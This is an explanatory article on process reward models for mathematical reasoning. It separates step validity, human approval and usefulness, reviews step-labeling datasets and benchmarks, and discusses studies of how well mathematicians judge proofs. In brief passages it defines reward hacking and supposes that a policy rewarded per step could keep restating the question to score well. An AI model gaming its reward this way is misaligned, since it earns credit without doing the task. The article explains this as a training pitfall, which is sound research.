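# Human approval of reasoning steps and whether those steps help reach the answer

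## What is the difference between a step that looks correct and a step that leads to the correct answer?

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text before it. When it works on a mathematics problem, it usually writes a solution in steps and gives its answer at the end. A step is a part of the solution that a reader can judge separately, usually a line or a short paragraph. The whole sequence of steps is the reasoning trace, and researchers call the model that writes it the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, and means a rule for choosing the next action, which here is the next step.

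Policies, the models that write solutions, make mistakes, and people cannot read all of their output. Developers therefore train a second model, a reward model, to score solutions. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores the whole solution and learns from solutions labeled by whether the final answer is right. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI built both kinds, starting from GPT-4. The ORM needed no human labels because a program could compare final answers with an answer key, but people had to mark each step of the solutions used to train the PRM.

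A reward model can help choose among finished solutions. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N solutions to the same problem, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, 16 attempts contain at least one right solution about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), and a perfect reward model would find it.

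A PRM scores each step of a solution, so best-of-N also needs a rule for combining the scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if one reads each score as a probability. *SCAN* (2025), a paper on training PRMs from automatic labels, uses the lowest step score instead, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the average for its standard PRM. Multiplication tends to lower the scores of longer solutions, since even twenty steps that each score 0.98 have a product of only 0.67.

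The other use is training by reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes solutions, a reward model or an answer checker scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded text more likely. *VeriGate* (2026) combines rewards for the final answer with rewards for individual steps, and describes the tradeoff between them. A final-answer reward is reliable when the checker is trustworthy, but it is a single number for the whole trace and doesn't directly show which steps helped. Step rewards provide much denser feedback, but they come from a learned model, which may be biased or miscalibrated and may lead to reward hacking, where the policy raises its measured reward without doing better at the intended task.

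All this leaves open what a step's score should measure. Lightman and colleagues see it as an advantage that step labels reward a "human-endorsed" line of reasoning. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that step rewards exist to help the policy reach the final answer, and that a policy may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way. The two positions often favour the same steps. Cases where they differ are easier to see if we separate three properties that a phrase like "a good step" can cover.

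### Validity, approval and usefulness

Validity is a relation between a step and what precedes it. Lee and Hockenmaier's survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) reports two common definitions. In factual and commonsense reasoning, a step is valid if it follows from the earlier steps or, on a looser definition, if it does not contradict them. In mathematics and logic, researchers usually mean correctness, meaning that the calculation is accurate or the conclusion follows from the premises. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) extends the idea to whole traces, which it calls valid when the steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. None of these definitions depends on readers' opinions, so a step can be valid even if every reader doubts it.

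A step is approved when a person finds it acceptable, or when a model predicts that a person would. Approval estimates whether the step is valid, and it can be wrong. In one problem from the paper by Lightman and colleagues, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The policy's solution correctly counts 30 possible exchanges, then states that there are five ways to exchange the same color, since there are five colors. That step sounds reasonable, and the process reward model (PRM) did not reject it. But after Alice's move, Bob's bag holds two balls of the color she moved, so there are ten ways, and the correct answer is 1/3, not the solution's 1/6.

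Approval may also reflect more than whether a labeler thinks a step is valid. The labelers in that project gave their top mark only to valid steps that also moved toward the solution, so they were partly predicting success.

Usefulness is how much a step changes a specified solver's chance of reaching the correct final answer. Lee and Hockenmaier call it utility and find two interpretations of it in the literature. Under the first, a step is useful if it belongs to a known correct solution. Their example is the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers by basic arithmetic. With 4, 5, 6 and 7, a useful first move is 5 + 7 = 12, because a correct solution continues with 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. Under the second, usefulness depends on the probability of reaching the correct answer after the step. The second suits mathematics better, because a problem may have many routes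 to its answer and a reference solution shows only one.

The same puzzle shows that a valid step may not help reach the answer. Suppose a player begins with 4 + 5 = 9. The arithmetic is correct, but the remaining numbers are 9, 6 and 7, and no combination of them makes 24, so the player has lost unless the rules allow going back. A language model can go back by writing that it will try something else, which is one reason its dead ends are seldom final. The opposite failure also occurs. Lee and Hockenmaier describe shortcut reasoning, in which a model writes invalid steps but still gets the right answer, having in effect guessed it directly from the question.

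### Value, step value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has exact terms for the chance of success. Setlur and colleagues apply them to solutions as follows. The state s is the problem together with the steps written so far. The action a is the next step. A finished solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the correct one, and 0 otherwise. Then:

- the value V(s) is the probability that the policy reaches the correct answer when it continues from s;
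- the step value Q(s, a) is that probability once the policy has written step a;
- the advantage is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

V(s) is also the average of Q(s, a) over the next steps the policy might write, weighted by how often it writes each one, so the advantages of the policy's own steps average to zero under the same weights. A positive advantage therefore means that a step is better than what this policy would typically write from that state. A step with Q = 0.75 has an advantage of 0.35 in a state where V = 0.40, but an advantage of −0.15 in a state where V = 0.90.

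The advantage has a second description, as a change in prediction. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, work with the temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward for the present action, s′ is the state that follows, and γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. The formula compares a prediction made before the action with a better-informed one made just after it. Psychologists and neuroscientists know the same quantity as the reward prediction error, as Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, points out. By definition, the expected size of r + γV(s′) after taking action a in state s is Q(s, a). Subtracting V(s) leaves the advantage, so the expected temporal-difference error of an action equals its advantage. This holds only if V is accurate. With a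 poor estimate of V the error term is a biased estimate of the advantage.

For written solutions the formula becomes simpler still, for reasons that Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, spell out. There is no reward until the solution ends, so r is zero for every step but the last. Researchers usually do not discount, so γ is 1. And adding a given step to a given text always produces the same longer text, so chance plays no part in what the next state will be. What remains is

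A = V(after the step) − V(before the step).

This is why some authors call the advantage "progress". The last step's advantage is calculated the same way, except that the actual result, 1 or 0, replaces the later prediction.

Over a whole trace, these differences sum to the final result minus the starting value, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. If a policy starts at 0.40, its advantages total 0.60 when it gets the answer right and −0.40 when it gets it wrong, regardless of the number of steps. Padding the trace with acceptable steps that leave the chance of success unchanged adds nothing to either total.

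Reinforcement learning also uses the advantage in training. The standard update makes an action more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. So even when only final answers are rewarded, training in principle favors the individual steps that help reach them. In practice, it is hard to determine which steps deserve the credit, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

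### Four possible steps from one state

This example compares approval with advantage, using invented numbers. A policy is partway through an algebra problem, in a state with V = 0.40, and might write any of four steps next.

Suppose a policy has a 0.40 chance of solving a problem, and let Q be its chance of success after the next step. If it restates the question accurately, a reader approves the step, but Q stays at 0.40. If it makes a valid substitution that leads to a dead end, a reader who checks the algebra also approves, but Q falls to 0.15 because the policy now succeeds only if it notices and turns back. If it finds the key substitution, which is also valid, Q rises to 0.75. If it correctly guesses an intermediate result but gives no justification, a reader rejects the step, yet Q is 0.70 because the policy can continue from a true result however it got there.

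| | Helpful (A > 0) | Not helpful (A ≤ 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Key substitution: Q = 0.75, A = +0.35 | Restating the question: Q = 0.40, A = 0. Valid substitution into a dead end: Q = 0.15, A = −0.25 |
| Rejected | Unjustified guess that happens to be right: Q = 0.70, A = +0.30 | None of the four; a plain arithmetic slip would usually belong here |

The value of 0.40 has to be the average of the four step values, weighted by how often the policy takes each step. This holds if the policy restates the question 65% of the time, takes the dead-end step 20% of the time, finds the key substitution 10% of the time and guesses 5% of the time. A reader would then approve of 95% of the steps the policy writes at this point, while 15% of them help.

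The large share for restatement is less artificial than it may look. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated advantages for model-written steps on a subset of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and found that most steps had little or no advantage. In one solution they show, a single step was decisive, and the model always reached the correct answer after it.

Approval can still be useful despite the results in the table, as the lucky guess shows. Its advantage of +0.30 applies only to this guess, in this state, which happened to be right. Suppose the policy habitually guesses at such points and is right one time in five, with a 0.70 chance of success after a right guess and 0.05 after a wrong one. Guessing then succeeds with an average probability of 0.18, far below 0.40. A reader who rejects the lucky guess is wrong about its effect on this solution but may well be right about the habit.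 The dead end is a stronger objection to approval, because the step itself contains no error and a reader would have to look ahead to see the problem.

### A trigonometry problem

A real problem from Lightman and colleagues has the same structure. The task is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which their GPT-4 policy solved in 0.1% of attempts. They say the rate is so low because it is hard to choose which identities help.

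The successful solution begins by remarking that 100° is not a special angle, so some identities will be needed. That is true and gets the policy almost nowhere. It then writes the tangent as sine over cosine, puts everything over cos 100°, and applies the double-angle identity in reverse to turn 4 sin 100° cos 100° into 2 sin 200°. Reducing the angles gives

(2 sin 20° − cos 10°) / sin 10°.

Here the solution rewrites 20° as 30° − 10°. The difference identity then turns 2 sin 20° into cos 10° − √3 sin 10°, the cosines cancel, and the answer is −√3.

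At the same point, the policy could have applied the double-angle identity again and replaced sin 20° with 2 sin 10° cos 10°. This step is equally correct, but it produces cos 10° (4 sin 10° − 1) / sin 10°, which is no closer to a plain number. Someone who checks only whether the identity holds has to approve both steps and has no reason to prefer the one that finishes the problem.

The PRM still ranked a correct solution first among 1,860 attempts, of which about two would be correct at a 0.1% success rate. In mathematics, a finished solution whose steps are all valid ends in a correct answer, so a model that judges validity well can pick out correct solutions from finished attempts without recognizing which steps were insightful. Validity and usefulness differ in the middle of a solution, where every step so far can be valid without leading toward the answer. This difference matters most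 when scores are used to guide a policy before it has finished a solution, or to train it on which steps to write.

### Who continues the solution

Researchers can't determine V or Q from the text of a solution, so they estimate them with rollouts, which are sampled continuations from a partial solution to a final answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues have the policy complete a partial solution several times and use the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer as the estimate. The model that writes the rollouts is called the completer, and it may be the policy itself or another model.

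The estimates are rough when rollouts are few. Li and colleagues stress that if K of N rollouts succeed, K/N is only a sample and would differ on another try. With 16 rollouts from a state whose true value is 0.40, the typical error is about 0.12. An advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so its typical error is larger, about 0.17. Estimates this precise can separate the key substitution from the dead end in the example above, but not a restatement from a step that helps slightly.

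More rollouts reduce this noise, but usefulness still depends on the completer by definition. Setlur and colleagues describe a very capable solver that succeeds from nearly any state. If V is 0.98, no step can have an advantage above 0.02, and the key substitution scores hardly better than restating the question. Advantages also shrink toward zero for a solver too weak to finish from any state. The same line of algebra can therefore be decisive for one model and irrelevant to another, even though it is equally valid for both.

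### One name for two kinds of model

The term "process reward model" (PRM) is used both for models that predict whether a step is correct and for models that predict whether it will lead to the correct answer. Lee and Hockenmaier sort PRM training data into validity data, which record whether each step is correct, and utility data, which record estimated chances of success. They found that recent papers often leave the kind of PRM unspecified, and that researchers commonly train on one kind of data and test on the other. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) explain in a footnote that they mean step correctness, since other authors use the term for models that estimate eventual success.

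In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba would reserve the name "process reward model" (PRM) for models that judge whether the current step is correct. They would call models that predict whether a step will lead to the correct answer "value models". They had trained PRMs on steps labeled by rollout, in which a model completes the solution from a given step and the label depends on whether it reaches the correct answer. They came to see that such labels suit a value model rather than a model meant to find errors, because the completing model can recover from a wrong step and reach the right answer, or go wrong after a right one.

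In the four-step example, an accurate correctness predictor gives high scores to the restatement, the dead end and the key substitution, and a low score to the guess. An accurate value predictor gives them, in that order, 0.40, 0.15, 0.75 and 0.70. The labeling rule can obscure this difference. In one version, Zhang and colleagues ran eight rollouts from each step and marked the step correct if any of them reached the right answer. Under that rule, the dead end, which has a 15% chance of reaching the right answer in each rollout, is marked correct about 73% of the time, and the guess is almost always marked correct.

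## What are people asked to judge when they label a step?

What a correctness-predicting reward model learns from human labels depends on the question the labelers answered. Lee and Hockenmaier describe PRM800K as the most popular training set of this kind and list it under validity data. Lightman and colleagues collected it for their GPT-4 reward model, and it has about 800,000 labels on steps from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. The labelers judged whether each step was valid, but also whether it made progress, was a sensible thing to try, and could be checked quickly by a reader.

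### The three labels in PRM800K

Labelers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in its context, and contains only calculations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also progresses toward the solution. Every other step is negative, including correct steps that are hard to check or unreasonable to attempt.

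These definitions come from the paper's appendix. In the main text, Lightman and colleagues describe neutral more loosely, as a label for ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The two descriptions cover different steps. For example, an accurate restatement of the question is neutral under the appendix's definition, even though it isn't ambiguous. Among later researchers, Lee and Hockenmaier follow the main text and treat neutral as a label for borderline cases that labelers are unsure about. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, follow the appendix and take it to mean a correct step that makes no progress.

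The full instructions, which OpenAI released with the data, fit Xia and colleagues' reading better. The labels in the instructions are great, okay and bad. An okay step is one that a person might well write but that adds nothing, such as a repeated fact or a complaint that the problem is hard. The labeler must be able to check a great step in about 30 seconds. If checking a step seems to require pencil and paper, the step is bad, even if it is correct. The label therefore partly measures legibility, or how easily a reader can follow and check the reasoning.

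To be great, a step must also be something a smart person might reasonably try. It can lead nowhere, as long as this isn't immediately obvious, because OpenAI wanted models to learn to recover from failed attempts. "Progress" here means how promising a step looks when the model takes it, which can differ from its effect on the chance of success. A labeler following these instructions could give the highest rating to the dead-end substitution in the earlier algebra example. If the dead end were obvious, the rating would drop straight to bad, even though the algebra would be just as valid.

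Another example in the instructions concerns the last digit of 2^10,000. A solution might list 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, noting each last digit. The early lines should be rated great because they help the solver understand the problem. Later lines only delay the observation that the last digits repeat, so the labeler should switch from great to okay somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰. The later lines are equally valid, but they are rated lower because the earlier ones already show the pattern. In this respect the rating resembles the advantage, which also depends on the progress already made in the solution.

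Lightman and colleagues showed labelers the correct final answer, which sometimes helped the labelers notice their own misunderstandings. They withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing labelers toward one way of solving the problem. A labeler who wanted to know whether a step would lead to the answer therefore had to work it out or guess.

OpenAI explains the data format with a real record, in which the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The policy's solution begins by stating that it needs the largest positive integer that divides both numbers. The labeler rated this step 0, the code for neutral, and OpenAI's comment explains that the step is not incorrect but makes no progress. The next step proposes factoring both numbers into primes and looking for common factors. The labeler rated this 0 too, although the reference solution uses the same method. That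 rating may understate the step's usefulness, but if GPT-4 would have factored the numbers anyway, announcing the plan changed little. The third step incorrectly factors 200,000 as 2⁹ · 5⁴ instead of 2⁶ · 5⁵, and the labeler rated it −1. The remaining 13 steps, including a correct remark that one should take the lowest power of each shared prime, have no ratings.

### Collecting the labels in two phases

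Lightman and colleagues first collected labels one step at a time. The model offered several possible next steps, the labeler rated them, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if none were positive. If every option was negative, the labeler could write a step. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made "frustratingly slow progress", or in negative steps that labelers had to keep correcting.

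These stalls show that a solution can keep passing a test of reasonableness without getting closer to an answer. They are weaker evidence that approval causes stalling, because the procedure used neutral steps only when the policy produced no positive ones, and Lightman and colleagues do not report how many solutions stalled. In the data from this phase, 85.1% of solutions end correctly, though labelers helped some of them by writing steps themselves.

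The first phase supplied only about 5% of the dataset. In the second, the policy wrote whole solutions before labeling began, so a stalling solution could no longer go on indefinitely, and labeling stopped at the first negative step. In each of ten rounds, the researchers ranked new solutions with their current best PRM, picked high-scoring ones with wrong final answers ("convincing wrong-answer" solutions) for people to label, and retrained the PRM on the resulting labels. Apart from occasional grading errors, the PRM must have missed at least one mistake in each of these solutions, so the labels were likely to be useful for training.

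This made the second phase mainly a search for errors. Only 13.2% of its solutions end correctly, even though 74.1% of the labeled steps are correct. The quality checks also focused on errors. Researchers marked the steps that they considered reasonable to call incorrect, and labelers had to agree with them at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. This tested whether labelers could tell negative steps from the rest, but not whether they could tell positive steps from neutral ones, which is the distinction that requires judging progress. Because labelers stopped at the first error, the data also contains little information about recovery, even though a policy that notices and fixes its mistake may still have a good chance of success.

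### How the neutral label dropped out of the score

The PRM learned to predict the probability of each of the three labels. To rank solutions, Lightman and colleagues needed one score per step, so they had to decide whether to count neutral as positive or negative. They tried both, and they combined step scores either by multiplying them or by taking the lowest. The table gives the percentage of 500 held-out MATH problems answered correctly when the PRM chose among up to 1,860 solutions to each.

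| | Product of step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

With 500 problems, the gap in the first column is four problems, and the gap in the second is one problem in the other direction. Lightman and colleagues chose the product and counted neutral as positive, so a restatement of the question could score as well as the key idea in a solution.

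Such small gaps are unsurprising. Best-of-N gives credit for the final answer of the chosen solution, and a harmless restatement doesn't change that answer. Right and wrong solutions can both contain neutral steps, so penalizing those steps lowers the scores of both. OpenAI also discarded solutions that didn't reach an answer within 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the candidates couldn't include solutions that stalled endlessly, as some did in the first phase.

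Best-of-N accuracy can hide much larger differences in how well PRMs judge steps. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested PRMs on finding flawed steps and on choosing the best of eight solutions to problems from MATH and a set of olympiad questions. Across seven PRMs, the scores for judging steps ranged from 47.0 to 65.5, while average accuracy in choosing solutions stayed between 72.7% and 75.1%. The two rankings were practically uncorrelated (−0.05). Seven models is a small sample, and their order is partly luck when accuracies are this close. Still, the narrow range of accuracies shows that one PRM can be much worse than another at judging steps and almost as good at choosing solutions.

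Training a policy on the same labels differs from ranking finished solutions because the policy can change what it writes. Suppose a PRM that counts neutral as positive gives a restatement 0.99 and a difficult but necessary substitution 0.90. This hardly matters when ranking finished solutions, because any solution that solves the problem has to include the difficult step. But if the policy is rewarded for each step's score during training, restating the question earns a higher immediate reward than attempting the substitution, and the policy can restate it again at the next step. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not study reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from their scores how a policy would respond. Their first phase was closer to that situation than best-of-1,860 was, since its labels influenced which step came next.

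### Other projects, other questions

Before PRM800K, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues collected step labels for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, for *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Their annotators looked for the first "major mistake" in a solution. A step counts as one if its information is incorrect, or if the solver can no longer reach the correct solution without undoing it. The second condition is about usefulness, at least in the limited sense of not blocking the solution. In the earlier Game of 24 puzzle, opening with 4 + 5 = 9 is a major mistake even though the sum is right. The condition is harder to apply to algebra, where the solver can leave a true but unhelpful equation in place and try something else.

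Uesato and colleagues labeled every step before the first major mistake correct and every step from there on incorrect. Each label therefore describes the solution up to that point, so a valid step that follows a major mistake is still labeled incorrect. They gave no extra credit for progress. They point out that a policy that maximizes these scores from a correct partial solution typically picks the step least likely to introduce a mistake. Restating the question is about as unlikely to introduce a mistake as any step can be.

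These annotators, unlike those for PRM800K, saw a reference solution, which can help someone recognize a dead end but can also bias them toward one method. When Uesato and colleagues initially asked annotators to correct mistaken steps, some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution even though the model had been following a different, valid approach.

The question changes again when a step is an action. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,731 step labels on tasks that require a model to combine tools such as web search, a calculator and Python. Annotators marked a step correct if it was a "reasonable action towards achieving the final answer", and incorrect if it was nonsensical, wrong or not reasonable in that sense. A web search is neither true nor false, so it is natural to judge it by its purpose. Annotators rewrote incorrect steps, and the model continued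 from the corrected version. If the model called another tool when it already had enough information, they could change the action to "Finish". Needless work could therefore count as an error, whereas under the PRM800K instructions it would often be neutral.

Applying each wording literally to the four steps from the algebra example gives different verdicts, none of which follows the advantage:

| Step | Advantage | Lightman and colleagues | Uesato and colleagues | Nath and colleagues |
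|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the question | 0 | Neutral | Correct | Unclear |
| Valid substitution into a dead end | −0.25 | Positive, or negative if the dead end is obvious | Correct, unless the solver must undo it | Correct if it looks reasonable |
| Key substitution | +0.35 | Positive if easy to check | Correct | Correct |
| Unjustified guess that happens to be right | +0.30 | Negative | Correct | Unclear |

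The lucky guess is acceptable under Uesato and colleagues' wording because it is true and the answer can still be reached, but it fails under the PRM800K instructions because a reader cannot easily verify it.

Defaults in annotation software can determine some of these choices before a project begins. *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, from the documentation for the annotation program Potato, describes a default mode in which the annotator clicks the first incorrect step and the program marks every earlier step correct. The program also has an optional neutral label, but a team that keeps the default will have no record of which correct steps made progress.

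### Scoring redundancy separately

Xia and colleagues trained models on PRM800K to give each step two scores instead of merging neutral labels with positive ones. Validity is the probability that the label is positive or neutral, which Lightman and colleagues used for ranking. Redundancy is the probability that it is neutral. Each solution receives the lowest validity score and the highest redundancy score among its steps.

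Xia and colleagues found that redundant steps were harder for models to detect than invalid ones. Their best model gave a randomly chosen redundant step a higher redundancy score than a randomly chosen non-redundant step 72.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same model reached 89.5% on the equivalent test for invalid steps. Unfamiliar writing does not explain the gap, because the redundancy test used solutions from PRM800K, whose style the model had seen in training, while the invalid steps came from less familiar solutions. They attribute the gap to the ambiguity of redundancy. The PRM800K instructions support this explanation, since they allow a labeler to rate the definition of n! as great, because recalling it is the first step toward a solution, or as okay, because everyone knows it.

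Song and colleagues made redundancy a separate category in PRMBench. They took fully correct PRM800K solutions and had GPT-4o insert specified kinds of flaws, including redundant steps and circular reasoning. They call a step redundant if removing it doesn't affect the correctness of the solution. The PRMs they tested averaged 50.5 on redundancy, compared with 50 for random guessing and 80.2 for human volunteers. They averaged 60.0 on factual errors, contradictions and similar faults. The largest PRM from Zhang and colleagues scored 73.9 on those faults but only 50.4 on redundancy, which is unsurprising because it learned to predict correctness and a redundant step contains no mistake. The highest PRM score on redundancy, 61.0, came from a model by Xia and colleagues that had learned neutral as a separate label, although their larger version scored only 54.8.

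Error labels can also reflect whether a step is useful. In one PRMBench solution, the problem has been reduced to a product of sines, but the policy writes out and applies the identity for a sum of sines. The identity and its first application are both correct, but neither helps with a product. Song and colleagues label both lines as errors, in the category for claims that contradict established facts, because the solution used the wrong formula.

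Researchers still use the separate redundancy score. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), for example, reports it alongside scores for contradictions and missing conditions in its PRMBench results. But a step is redundant in this sense if a reader could delete it from a finished solution, whereas usefulness concerns a solver that has yet to finish. In the algebra example, a reader could delete both the restatement and the dead end from a successful solution without harming it, but only the dead end lowered the policy's chance of success.

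## How well do people judge steps, and how far ahead do they look?

A labeler who follows the PRM800K instructions must judge whether a step is valid and whether it looks promising. A person can do one well and the other badly, because checking validity takes only the problem and the lines written so far, while judging promise means predicting what will happen next. Researchers in mathematics education have studied how people check validity, usually with short proofs. In the closest experiments on foresight, people train a simulated dog or a small robot by praising and scolding it.

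### Checking whether an argument is valid

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, had eight research-active mathematicians at a regional American university think aloud while they judged arguments in number theory. Four of the arguments were students' attempts to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. Six of the eight mathematicians judged all four in less than ten minutes. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, report that all eight agreed on two of these arguments, one dissented on another, and two dissented on the remaining one. So 29 of the 32 verdicts matched the majority.

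Students do much worse. Weber describes an earlier study by Selden and Selden in which eight undergraduates judged the same four arguments and at first did no better than chance. In another, by Alcock and Weber, six of thirteen mathematics majors rejected a flawed proof in real analysis. All six would count as correct if a label recorded only the verdict, but only two had a legitimate reason.

Inglis and Alcock gave 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University the same six short arguments, including the four on divisibility by 3, and tracked their eye movements. Three of the arguments contain clear mistakes, and the validity of the other three is open to dispute.

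| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Undergraduates who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Divisibility by 3, with muddled cases (clear mistake) | 0 | 9 |
| Divisibility by 3, assuming the conclusion (clear mistake) | 0 | 11 |
| Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1 (clear mistake) | 0 | 8 |
| Divisibility by 3, by contradiction | 7 | 11 |
| Divisibility by 3, in one unexplained leap | 5 | 4 |
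| The integral of 1/x, by a limit | 6 | 11 |

The mathematicians caught every clear mistake, while the undergraduates accepted the faulty arguments in 28 of 54 verdicts. But the mathematicians split almost evenly on each disputed argument, so two picked at random would have agreed on it less than half the time.

The faulty argument that fooled the most undergraduates starts with a number n whose square is a multiple of 3 and immediately assumes what it is supposed to prove, that n = 3m. The algebra that follows is correct. The line n = 3m is true but unproven, like the lucky guess in the earlier algebra example, so a reader will approve it unless they check whether it follows from the line before.

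The eye movements may explain why students miss such mistakes. Students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, compared with 45% for mathematicians. The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighboring lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock interpret as a search for the unstated reason one line follows from another.

Some of Weber's mathematicians said they read through a proof for the big picture before checking the details, but the eye movements in the later study don't fit that description. On average, mathematicians spent half their reading time on an argument before first looking at its last line, and undergraduates spent about two-thirds. The checking task may not explain this, because Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences between people reading to check a proof and people reading to understand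 it. People might read longer proofs differently. Still, these mathematicians checked the lines roughly in order, without first finding out where they led, which is reasonable for judging validity but poorly suited to judging whether a step will help.

### Why experts disagree

The even splits could mean that some mathematicians overlooked a flaw, or that mathematicians have different standards. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians about a single argument from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians accepted the argument more often than pure mathematicians did. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Yet those who accepted it usually did not change their judgment when they read an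 objection raised by other mathematicians. If they had just overlooked a flaw, reading the objection should have changed their minds, so different standards seem the better explanation.

Mathematicians disagree much more about some arguments than others. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019), 94 mathematicians judged five arguments. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that agreement was above 98% on three conventional proofs, while 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% a visual one. The disputed arguments in the Loughborough study used ordinary methods but left definitions or justifications for the reader to supply. One mathematician thought the argument about 1/x was "probably valid" but objected to its hidden assumptions. Steps written by language models often leave out justifications too, so two competent labelers can disagree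 about a step without either making a mistake.

Who people think wrote an argument also affects how they judge it. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged six arguments, and they evaluated identical arguments differently depending on whether the researchers attributed them to a student or to a fellow mathematician. People who label a model's steps usually know that a model wrote them, which could make them stricter or more forgiving.

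### Checking steps written by models

The human baseline in PRMBench gives a rough idea of how well people find errors in this kind of text. Song and colleagues gave 450 solutions, 50 from each of the benchmark's nine categories, to three volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent. The volunteers scored 83.8 overall, compared with 68.8 for the best models in the original tests, from around the start of 2025. Missed errors and false alarms both lower the score, so it is not the percentage of steps the volunteers judged correctly.

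The volunteers' scores on the eight categories with flawed steps ranged from 80.2, for redundant steps, to 86.1, for false claims made with confidence. They scored 96.2 on solutions with no errors. Each volunteer judged three whole categories, so the low score for redundancy may reflect the person who judged it rather than how hard redundancy is to spot. Because no two volunteers judged the same category, the experiment also can't show how often two people would have agreed.

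The benchmark contains some mistakes, which may have lowered the human score. Other volunteers checked a tenth of it and judged slightly over 92% of GPT-4o's changes correct and reasonable. Errors that GPT-4o inserts on request may also be easier or harder to spot than errors a policy makes while trying to solve a problem.

Professional graders may accept a proof that contains invalid steps. Scientific American reported on a 2026 project in which experts graded AI-written proofs. The team counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, much as a journal accepts a paper with minor revisions, though some answers were still borderline. A labeler judging one step at a time would have to reject the flawed steps in such a proof.

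### Judging whether a step is useful

The proof-checking studies above asked people whether an argument was valid, not whether a given line would help someone finish. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, found that mathematicians disagreed widely about the precision and utility of a single proof. *As Thurston Says* recounts that 112 mathematicians rated how well twenty adjectives described the proof, and their answers fell into three groups. Two groups considered the proof useful, though one of them also found it imprecise and unattractive, and the third rated it low on everything. Neither field nor career stage explained group membership. Utility here means a finished proof's value to mathematicians, not a step's usefulness to a solver, but the result is a reason not to assume that experts agree on what is useful.

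In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) used a different method and got the opposite result. They asked 38 mathematicians to compare several proofs of the same proposition and found extremely high agreement about which ones explained it better. The two studies asked about different qualities, so the method may not account for the whole difference. Still, it may be easier to say which of two steps is more promising than to rate one alone.

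Some of the clearest figures on judging individual steps come from automated judges. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) trained a PRM for models that answer questions by searching a document collection. A step can be a search query, a final answer, or a thought that leads to neither. One language model, QwQ-32B, labeled every step good or bad, with instructions to label a step bad if it added no information, for instance by restating the question. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, then relabeled a sample of 500 steps under the same criteria.

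They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

| Kind of step | Steps compared | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Search query | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Thought | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

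The two models agreed on 28 of the 50 thoughts, when chance would produce about 25 matches. With so few thoughts, the true κ could plausibly be as high as 0.4, still far below the figure for answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the fact that deciding whether a thought provides new, useful information is subjective.

The instructions to QwQ-32B included the correct answer and the whole sequence of steps. The model could compare a final answer with the correct one and see which documents a search had returned, but it had nothing similar to check a thought against. So access to the outcome was not enough to make its judgments of thoughts reproducible.

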